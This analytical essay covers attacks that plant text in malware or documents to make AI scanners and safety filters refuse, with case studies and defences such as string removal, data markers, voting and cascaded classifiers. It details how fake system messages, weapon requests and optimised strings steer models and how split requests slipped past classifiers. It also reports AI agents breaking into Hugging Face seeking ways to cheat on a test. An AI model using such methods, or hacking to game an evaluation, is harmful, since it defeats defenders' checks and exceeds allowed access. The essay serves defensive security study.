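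The program contains 38 fake system messages, each about a line long and together about 3.5 kilobytes. Most describe technical faults, such as an expired login, a full disk or a lack of memory. Others describe a security problem encountered during the analysis. The messages imitate the markers an AI analysis tool might put around its data, so a model could mistake them for reports from the tool. SentinelLABS believes the aim was to make the model stop early, shorten its analysis or refuse.

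This isn't quite a false-positive attack on a content filter, because a model that stops when the disk appears full hasn't classified anything as forbidden. The fake security warnings come closer, since a model might refuse to continue because the session appears unsafe. But a badly designed scanner would treat these outcomes the same way, because each leaves it without a verdict.

SentinelLABS examined the program without running it and reports no test of whether the messages affect any model. It also reports that none of VirusTotal's static engines, which inspect files without running them, had flagged the sample by the time of the report. This is weak evidence that the messages work, because such engines mostly look for known code and file patterns, so a story about a full disk should not affect them.

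### GuardBreaker

At the end of August 2026, ESET reported finding a malicious script that contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used the script in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to install MATCHBOIL, a malware downloader that only this group is known to use.

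Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* reports that UAC-0099 usually targets transport and energy organisations and has handed over confirmed targets to Sandworm, a hacking unit linked to Russian military intelligence. If that is right, the technique had spread from thieves of developers' passwords to a group that supports a state's operations. GuardBreaker was also much simpler than the Hades comment, with a short request instead of a long fake document.

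ESET takes the comment as a sign that UAC-0099 expected to find an AI system in the target's defences. It notes that in other recent attacks the group's malware checked for IDA and Wireshark, which analysts use to study code and network traffic. These checks show that the group tries to avoid analysis, but IDA is more likely to be running on a malware researcher's computer than on a power company's, so the comment may have been meant for researchers who obtained the script later. ESET doesn't claim that GuardBreaker worked.

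### JFrog's test of one file

Cohen works for JFrog, which sells software for storing and checking packages. In June 2026 he and his colleagues tested a file from a related Shai-Hulud wave, which spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript. The file opened with text about classified documents on weapon systems. They gave it to several models through chat websites, programming interfaces (APIs) and the coding agent Claude Code, and on a local computer.

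Claude's guardrails blocked the analysis in every setup. Gemini's blocked it over the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read to the end and reported both the planted text and the hidden program.

Pasting a file into a chat window can give a misleading picture of how an automated scanner will handle it. Gemini's chatbot answer would have suggested that the model could handle this file, but a scanner using the API would have received no analysis. The reverse happened with ChatGPT's blocked names, which stopped the chatbot but not the API.

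Cohen attributes the difference between the models' results to whether a guardrail ran before the analysis. That explanation is too simple for ChatGPT, which also has safety filters. Those filters evidently didn't block this file.

In the blocked cases he observed, the model had often started to point out the suspicious code and the planted text before the guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal, which fits how Anthropic's exchange classifier works. The user lost the finding, but the model had read at least part of the program, contrary to his claim that the attack prevents it from reading a single line.

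The position of the planted text probably matters less than it seems. Cohen points out that a guardrail that checks the entire input would react to the text even if it came at the end of the file. Putting it first mainly helps against agents that read a file in pieces and might stop before they reach the program.

The results of Cohen's test are hard to generalise. He doesn't say how many runs he did, so readers can't tell a setup that blocked the file once from one that would block it every time. He also doesn't identify the model versions, and he warns that results will change as companies adjust their guardrails. The test is a vendor's demonstration, and JFrog has a commercial interest in showing that a general-purpose model isn't enough to check packages.

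Cohen does not report testing the same file without the planted text about weapons. Malicious code can itself trigger a filter for cyberattacks, so some of the blocks might have occurred anyway. Without this comparison, which would have been easy to make, the test shows that these setups failed on a real malicious file but not how much the planted text contributed.

### Talos's 84 samples

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a larger study from Cisco's threat research group, Talos, describes 84 malware samples that contain text meant to influence AI analysis. The samples, collected between January 2025 and July 2026, belong to four families. In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs.

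This is much lower than the rate at which Claude blocked JFrog's file, but the two results measure different things. The 35% isn't a refusal rate, because a false "clean" verdict also favours the attacker, so it can't show how often text on a forbidden subject stops an analysis. In FRUITSHELL, the earliest of the four families, the planted text describes the file as harmless and doesn't mention anything a content filter would forbid. Whether a model accepts that description depends on its judgement, whereas a refusal may come from a classifier that doesn't assess whether the file is malware.

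The 35% figure is also for the best techniques, so the typical one must have done worse. An attacker can't simply retry a failed attempt either, because the defender decides how often to scan a file. But an attacker who spreads hundreds of copies needs only some of them to get through.

Fetterman also found that attackers copy these texts from each other. Over 15 months, FRUITSHELL's comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four actors. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one such text, possibly the same one, to an instructor who teaches security staff to imitate attackers. It appeared in unrelated malware within a year of its first confirmed use in a real attack.

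### Intent and success

The planted texts are good evidence of what their authors wanted. A comment has no effect on a running program, and a programmer has no ordinary reason to begin one with a request for weapons instructions. Other parts of the Hades malware support the same conclusion, because they clearly show that its author expected developers to be using AI tools. Raj found that it stole access keys for AI coding assistants and added files to projects so that opening those projects in the assistants would start the malware.

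Someone who copies a comment from another script may know nothing about the target's defences and may never have tested whether the comment works. GuardBreaker therefore shows that UAC-0099 thought a request about nuclear weapons might help, but it is poor evidence that the Ukrainian target used an AI scanner.

Evidence of success in the field would have to show much more. Assume that an AI scanner would have caught the file if it had finished its analysis. The share of targets that the attacker gains by adding the text is then

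a · r · o · m,

where a is the share that use such a scanner, r is the chance that the text prevents a verdict, o is the chance that the system fails open, and m is the chance that every other check misses the file. Suppose half of the targets use an AI scanner, a fifth of those systems fail open, and the other checks miss the file half the time. If r is 35%, borrowing Talos's figure as a rough guess, the attacker gains

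0.5 × 0.35 × 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 1.8%

of the targets. The tests by JFrog and Talos are relevant only to r. None of the reports on Hades, macOS.Gaslight or GuardBreaker estimates o, and none identifies a working scanner that let a malicious file through because a model had refused.

A gain of 1.8% might still be worthwhile, since adding a comment takes almost no effort. But the comment also makes the file easier to recognise. Fetterman points out that the text has to be readable to influence a model, so defenders can always search for it. If more than 1.8% of targets caught the file only because of the planted text, the attacker would have done better to leave it out.

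Researchers mostly learn about planted text from files that somebody caught, so the lack of known successes is only weak evidence that the technique fails. If a scanner recorded a refusal as a clean result, nobody would have a reason to look at the file again until something else went wrong. Even then, the file's record would look much like that of any other approved package.

In the known cases, the texts didn't stop the companies that found them from detecting the malware. The attacker had uploaded the Hades packages with a JavaScript tool that Python developers don't normally use for this, which gave Endor Labs a clue that didn't depend on AI. The file JFrog found also had obvious warning signs, including a script that ran automatically during installation in a package supposed to contain no working code.

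### A refusal that nobody planted

Real attack data can stop an AI analysis without any planted text. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later explained that the agents were its own models, which were taking a test of their hacking skills and looking for information that would help them cheat on it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the data to leading commercial models over their APIs, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and code for exploiting security flaws. The disclosure didn't name the models, but Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) quotes a later Hugging Face report as stating that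 Anthropic's Opus and Fable models "refused a large part of that work". The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers.

Genuine attack material triggered the filters, which couldn't distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's. None of these accounts suggests that the agents had written anything to stop an AI analyst. This is over-refusal, as in Campbell and colleagues' study of student defenders. Unlike in the scanner cases, the staff could see the refusals and choose another model, and nobody mistook the missing analysis for a sign that the material was safe.

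A Cisco Talos newsletter claims that the refusals delayed Hugging Face's response to the attack. Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay and reports that its AI-assisted analysis took hours rather than the usual days. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack and was using open models to reconstruct it when the two companies' teams made contact. Any delay was therefore probably short, but a company that doesn't work with open models every day, as Hugging Face does, might have needed much longer to find a replacement.

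Logs often record the commands an intruder types, so an intruder could try to cause such refusals on purpose. Cisco Talos warns in another newsletter that refusals can slow or halt an automated investigation, whether or not the attacker intended them. A refusal during an investigation would be harder to deal with than one caused by a planted comment in a package. A scanner that gets no verdict can hold the package back, which only delays the developer. Investigators have no equally safe default during an attack, because the intruder can continue until someone works out what has happened.

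## Defences and what they cost

A filter normally blocks suspicious inputs. In a false-positive attack, blocking is what the attacker wants, because the user's permitted request goes unanswered. A useful defence has to remove or ignore the planted text and deal with the rest of the request.

### Removing known strings

An application can search incoming text for strings known to cause refusals and replace them before the text reaches the model. Frichette recommends doing this to everything that enters the prompt, including user messages, retrieved documents and tool output. This stops attacks that use a reserved string, such as Anthropic's old test string, and would also catch the malware comments that attackers copy word for word from each other.

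Searching for listed strings takes almost no computing power, but it misses any string that nobody has listed, and Zhang and colleagues' program can produce a new text on every run. The planted texts that Zhou and colleagues used to slow down guard models were fluent English, and a prompt-injection detector gave them a probability below 0.1% of being injections.

A malware scanner could delete all comments from a program before a model reads it. This wouldn't change what the program does, but an attacker could move the manipulative text into a variable that the program never uses. The scanner should also keep a copy of what it deletes because, as Cohen points out, text designed to manipulate an analyser is itself evidence against the file.

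### Marking outside content as data

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one sequence of tokens. Cohen compares this to SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the data separately from the command, but language models have no equivalent. Cohen advises that an application put a file between markers and tell the model to treat everything inside as material to analyse, but how reliably the model does this depends on its training. Attackers can also forge markers, as macOS.Gaslight's author apparently tried to do. Choosing a new random marker for each request would make forgery harder.

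Marking should help most against attacks like MutedRAG, which depend on the model following a planted instruction. It should help less against TabooRAG, whose documents contain false claims and no instructions. If a separate classifier checks the whole input, marking may not help at all, because a request for weapons instructions is still about weapons even between markers. Cohen doesn't report testing his advice on the file that JFrog's team examined.

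The guard must distinguish data from instructions, just as the main model must. In a small test on a coding agent, Zhou and colleagues planted text disguised as a security policy in project files. The agent's guardrail rated no action as high-risk without the text, but with it gave legitimate actions high and medium risk ratings that would have blocked them.

A more drastic form of separation is to check each part of the input by itself and drop any part the filter flags. If one of five retrieved documents triggers the filter, a search assistant can still answer from the other four. But checking parts separately makes it easier to hide harmful requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that people could get past Anthropic's earlier classifiers by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, and the company responded by having one classifier check the whole exchange. This makes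 it harder to hide a request by splitting it, but it also allows one planted part to get the whole exchange blocked.

### Perturbing the input and voting

Optimised texts depend on their exact tokens, so small random changes can break them. A filter can make several copies of a request, change random characters in each, and follow the majority of the verdicts. Suppose it checks five copies of an attacked request and the verdicts are independent. If the changes reduce the chance of blocking each copy to 30%, the majority blocks the request 16% of the time. If the chance per copy is still 70%, the majority blocks it 84% of the time. Voting helps only when the changes bring the chance per copy below half. Checking five copies also takes five times as much computation.

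Zhang and colleagues tested a perturbation method that Robey and colleagues had designed against jailbreaks. They also tested "resilient optimisation", in which the defender searches for a text that counteracts the attacker's. Without these defences, the attack blocked between 96.3% and 99.9% of safe requests, depending on the model. The defences lowered this, at best, to about 40%. The defences also made the filters less accurate when nobody was attacking. In the worst cases, the filters caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of safe ones.

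Random changes probably cause some of this damage because they also garble harmful requests. If the filter has only a 40% chance of catching each altered copy of a harmful request, a majority vote over five copies will catch the request 32% of the time.

A rough calculation shows how common attacks would have to be for such a defence to pay off. Suppose the filter normally blocks 0.5% of ordinary safe requests and 98% of attacked ones, and that the defence changes these rates to 10% and 40%. If a share x of safe requests is under attack, the defence reduces the total number of wrong blocks only if

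0.40x + 0.10(1 − x) < 0.98x + 0.005(1 − x),

which requires x to be above about 14%. This combines the best and worst results, which may come from different models, and it ignores the harmful requests that the weakened filter would miss.

For one user with a doctored template, x is 100%. An operator could therefore turn on the defence only for accounts with a sudden rise in refusals. But people who wanted forbidden answers could then provoke refusals on their own accounts to get the weaker filter.

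Zhang and colleagues conclude only that the two methods they tested were imperfect. Both were built to stop jailbreaks, so a method designed to reduce false positives might do better. Shi and colleagues tried blurring and smoothing the altered pictures, which did even less to stop the attack.

### Training on false positives

Developers can also train a filter on harmless inputs that it wrongly blocks. Li and Liu automated this for a prompt-injection guard. They gave the guard every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the guard flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o mini write harmless texts containing those tokens, added the texts to the training data and retrained the guard from scratch. *CAPTURE* (2025) takes a similar approach but puts the suspicious words into realistic contexts, using 339 harmless training examples from six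 subject areas.

Testing single tokens takes little compute but can't reveal combinations that look harmful. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion ordered pairs, and the shortest texts that worked against Llama Guard 3 were about eight tokens long. To find such combinations, a developer would have to run the attack, label the resulting inputs as permitted, retrain the guard on them and then attack it again. This is called adversarial training, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues report trying it.

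Training the guard on crafted texts would take a lot of computing power. A search with 40 candidate texts, 12 requests and 50 rounds needs 24,000 verdicts from the guard, so producing 1,000 training texts would need 24 million. The training might also weaken the guard, because some jailbreaks attach a meaningless string to a harmful request. The training data would need both harmful and permitted requests with such strings attached, so that the guard learned to judge the request and ignore the string.

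The improvements developers have reported come mostly from better training on ordinary requests. Anthropic built the first classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* for a public test of their resistance to jailbreaks. Those classifiers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The developers then greatly expanded the list of harmless topics used to generate training data, varied the training texts more and reset the thresholds. The rules about what to forbid stayed the same, and the false-positive rate fell to about 1.74%. Because the developers made these changes together, it isn't clear how much each one helped.

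Newer guards also do fairly well on test sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.00% on XSTest, or about 10 of its 250 safe questions, though nobody had optimised those questions to make the guard block them.

### A second classifier for suspicious cases

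A filter can send a suspicious request to a more accurate classifier before anyone blocks it. In Anthropic's 2026 system, a probe that reads Claude's internal activations checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores,

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier),

and refuses if z is above a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues compared this with three other designs. The table gives the share of real traffic that each design refused and its computing cost relative to the older one.

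| Design | Traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate classifiers for input and output | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic says its new system adds roughly 1% and describes its 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%. The rebuilt version had different rules and thresholds, so much of the 87% may have little to do with the new design, though the saving in computing power is much clearer.

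Requiring two classifiers to flag a request before blocking it helps more when inputs crafted for one rarely trigger the other. The pictures that Shi and colleagues altered to trigger one classifier triggered the others at most 3.7% of the time, so adding a second classifier with a different vision encoder would have prevented nearly every false block. The texts that Zhang and colleagues optimised on Llama Guard 3 also made Llama Guard 2 block 65.8% of safe requests, so adding Llama Guard 2 would have prevented only about a third of the errors. An attacker with both classifiers' weights could optimise against both.

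Requiring agreement also lets more harmful requests through. If each guard catches 95% of them and their errors are independent, only about 90% are caught by both. Anthropic limits this loss by setting a low threshold for the probe and combining the scores. But attackers could exploit the low threshold. If planted text made the probe escalate every request instead of 5.5% of them, the second classifier would have to process 18 times as many requests.

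Anthropic also argues that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output. That may be true of jailbreaks, but it is doubtful for false positives, because TabooRAG's planted documents pushed the activations of five open models towards those of refused requests.

Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a high score on one token wouldn't get a whole conversation flagged. This might also happen to reduce the effect of a very short planted text, unless the text raised the scores of the tokens after it. They don't report testing this.

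### What a low error rate on ordinary traffic shows

The 0.05% rate was measured on real requests from December 2025, and people almost never send an attacker's optimised text by chance. The system could therefore refuse every request containing such a text without visibly changing that rate. Shi and colleagues' guards blocked almost none of the test requests before the attack, but 70% to 86% afterwards.

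Testing against jailbreaks doesn't show how easily crafted text can make a filter refuse harmless questions. People spent over 1,700 hours trying to get harmful answers out of Anthropic's new system, in about 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report no similar search for texts that would make it refuse harmless questions. Resistance to jailbreaks could make such texts easier to find. The developers of the 2025 classifiers trained them to block attempts to set up coded communication, so harmless text that resembles a code might also cause refusals.

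A low error rate on ordinary traffic may mean that most harmless requests score well below the threshold, which would make an attack harder. But the rate doesn't measure how far planted text can move the score.

Wrongly blocking fewer harmless requests makes attacks easier to notice. In the invented service with a million requests, 200 extra refusals raised total blocks by about 3%. If the filter wrongly blocked only 0.05% of harmless requests, the total would be about 1,450, and the same attack would raise it by 14%. Frichette recommends alerts for sudden rises in refusals, and Zhang and colleagues advise users to check the whole chain of software by hand when many requests fail.

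### Recording a refusal as "no verdict"

If a refusal gets through all these defences, the software around the model still has to handle it. For malware scanners, Cohen advises treating a refusal as "no verdict" and sending the file to another kind of analysis or to a person.

Suppose a company scans 10,000 files a day and the model refuses 0.5% of them. If the scanner fails closed, those 50 files go to human review. If attackers then submit 500 more files with decoy text that makes the model refuse, the queue grows to 550. At ten minutes per file, the daily work rises from about 8 hours to 92. If the scanner fails open, all 550 files pass without review, and staff have no reason to suspect a problem.

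The company can shorten the queue without letting files through. It can search for the decoy text, run conventional malware checks and test files in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can do no harm. If these settle nine cases out of ten, people have to review 55 files. An extra 500 decoys in a day would also be obvious, because daily refusals average 50 and normally vary by only about 7. Ten decoys a day might go unnoticed in the totals, but reviewers could easily handle ten more files.

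Failing closed is more disruptive when the user is waiting. Zhou and colleagues tested a web-browsing agent on ten shopping tasks, with a guard that had to approve each action. The agent completed five tasks under normal conditions and four when a web page contained text that made the guard reason at length. They then limited the guard to 30 seconds per action. When the system allowed actions after a timeout, the agent completed six tasks, but it also entered payment details and submitted an order without the guard's approval. When the system blocked actions after a timeout, it stopped 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks.

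With ten tasks, the difference between five and six could easily be chance. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the timeouts let the agent past false alarms caused by the planted text, but this can't explain why the agent did better than in the normal run, which contained no planted text. The unreviewed payment is a more important result because it shows what failing open can permit.

A malware scanner can usually hold a file back without much harm, so the conclusion that the attacker wins whichever policy the defender chooses is too pessimistic in that case. A shopping agent could also use different rules for different actions, such as continuing to read pages after a timeout but asking the user before paying. The choice is harder for a robot, because both stopping and continuing may be dangerous.

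The default can also depend on a small programming decision. ShieldAgent, a guard for agents that control a desktop computer, normally ends its analysis with a marked answer. Zhou and colleagues' attack used up the guard's token limit before it produced that answer, and under the fail-closed setting the software treated the action as unsafe. If the software had checked only for the word "unsafe", it would have treated the action as safe.

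Failing closed is also hard to maintain if it inconveniences too many people. Shi and colleagues warn that frustrated users may turn the safety system off, which would leave them less protected than if they had kept a filter that occasionally failed open.

### Verified access and appeals

A provider could relax some filters for security professionals after checking who they are. This is more reliable than letting users state their purpose in the prompt. Anyone can do that, and in Campbell and colleagues' study, stated purposes were associated with more refusals. Planted text also can't change an account's permissions. The drawbacks are the identity checks, the delay before someone gets access, and the damage a thief could do with an approved account.

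In an August 2026 newsletter, Cisco Talos proposes that customers' security teams set their own guardrails and lift specific ones when an authorised person approves. It points out that human review of refusals takes time, which an intruder can use to finish an attack. Cisco sells security products and so has an interest in the question, but Hugging Face's staff did have to switch to an open model mid-investigation. The newsletter doesn't discuss the risk that an intruder who took over an authorised account could also lift the guardrails.

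Giving analysts access for cybersecurity work might not stop the known malware decoys, because the Hades and GuardBreaker comments contain requests about biological or nuclear weapons. A provider could exempt a malware analyst from its hacking filter but keep its weapons filter. One solution would be to let an approved scanner read anything but return only "malicious", "clean" or "no verdict". The scanner then couldn't give anyone weapons instructions, but analysts would lose the model's explanation of the code.

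Appeals help people who have no special access, but they usually come too late for the original request. The hospital pharmacist can't wait until tomorrow for an answer about paracetamol. Appeals are more useful when a block has lasting consequences, such as an account suspension after the filter flagged an altered landscape image under its sex crimes category.

Appeals can also reveal an attack. If twenty people appeal over the same picture, or over requests that share an odd phrase, a reviewer can find the common cause. In the invented service with 4,995 wrong blocks, an appeal rate of 2% would produce about 100 cases. But people can appeal only if they know that a filter blocked them, and a search assistant that replies "I don't know" gives no sign of a block. A provider that retrains its filter on successful appeals also has to watch for attackers who appeal against correct blocks to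 weaken the filter.

### Measuring robustness

Testing robustness to false-positive attacks requires a set of requests that people have checked against the written policy. Before the attack, the tester should record how many of them the filter blocks and keep the ones it gets wrong in the set, unlike Shi and colleagues, who replaced such requests before their test. The tester then uses some of the requests to search for texts to plant, and tries those texts on the other requests.

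Let A(B) be the set of texts that the search finds with a budget B, which covers the number of queries, the length of the text and any access to the guard's weights. The main result is

R(B) = max over a in A(B) of the share of test requests m with f(m ⊕ a) = 1.

The maximum matters because an attacker can discard the weaker results. If 19 searches produce texts that block 30% of requests and one produces a text that blocks 95%, the average is 33%, but the attacker will use the text that blocks 95%. Testers should report R for several query budgets, since a filter that withstands 1,000 queries may fail after 30,000. They can choose the best text on one group of requests and measure it on another, so that luck doesn't inflate the maximum.

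Testers need comparisons to show what caused a block. They can attach harmless text of the same length, or submit a malicious file with and without its decoy. JFrog didn't make that second comparison. Testers also need to repeat each case, because models don't always give the same answer. Cisco Talos, which compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings for security work, recommends several runs with the exact prompts and tools that analysts will use, and suggests recording the share of usable answers. It also found that more reasoning sometimes led to blocked responses.

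If the test includes a defence, the attacker should know about it and adapt to it. The results should include the share of harmful requests that the filter still catches, because a filter that passed everything would have a perfect R. The mitigation that Zhang and colleagues tested would have looked much better if they had reported only the fall in attack success.

Averages over all topics can hide a targeted attack. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examined probes that developers leave unchanged when they update the underlying model. One attack on the update targeted a single topic but kept the overall false-positive rate within 1.5 times that of a clean update in all 30 cases. At one attack setting, canaries (test items that an operator keeps to check for such failures) revealed every case in which the probe had stopped detecting what it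 should, but they gave only a rough estimate of the damage.

Another attack in the same study did not change the AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks harmful items above harmless ones. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more harmless requests cross a fixed threshold. Operators should also measure false positives at the threshold they use, and again after each update.

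None of these measurements shows what the rest of the system does when the model refuses. An operator can test this by submitting a harmless file that reliably makes the model refuse, then checking whether the system holds the file back or records it as clean.
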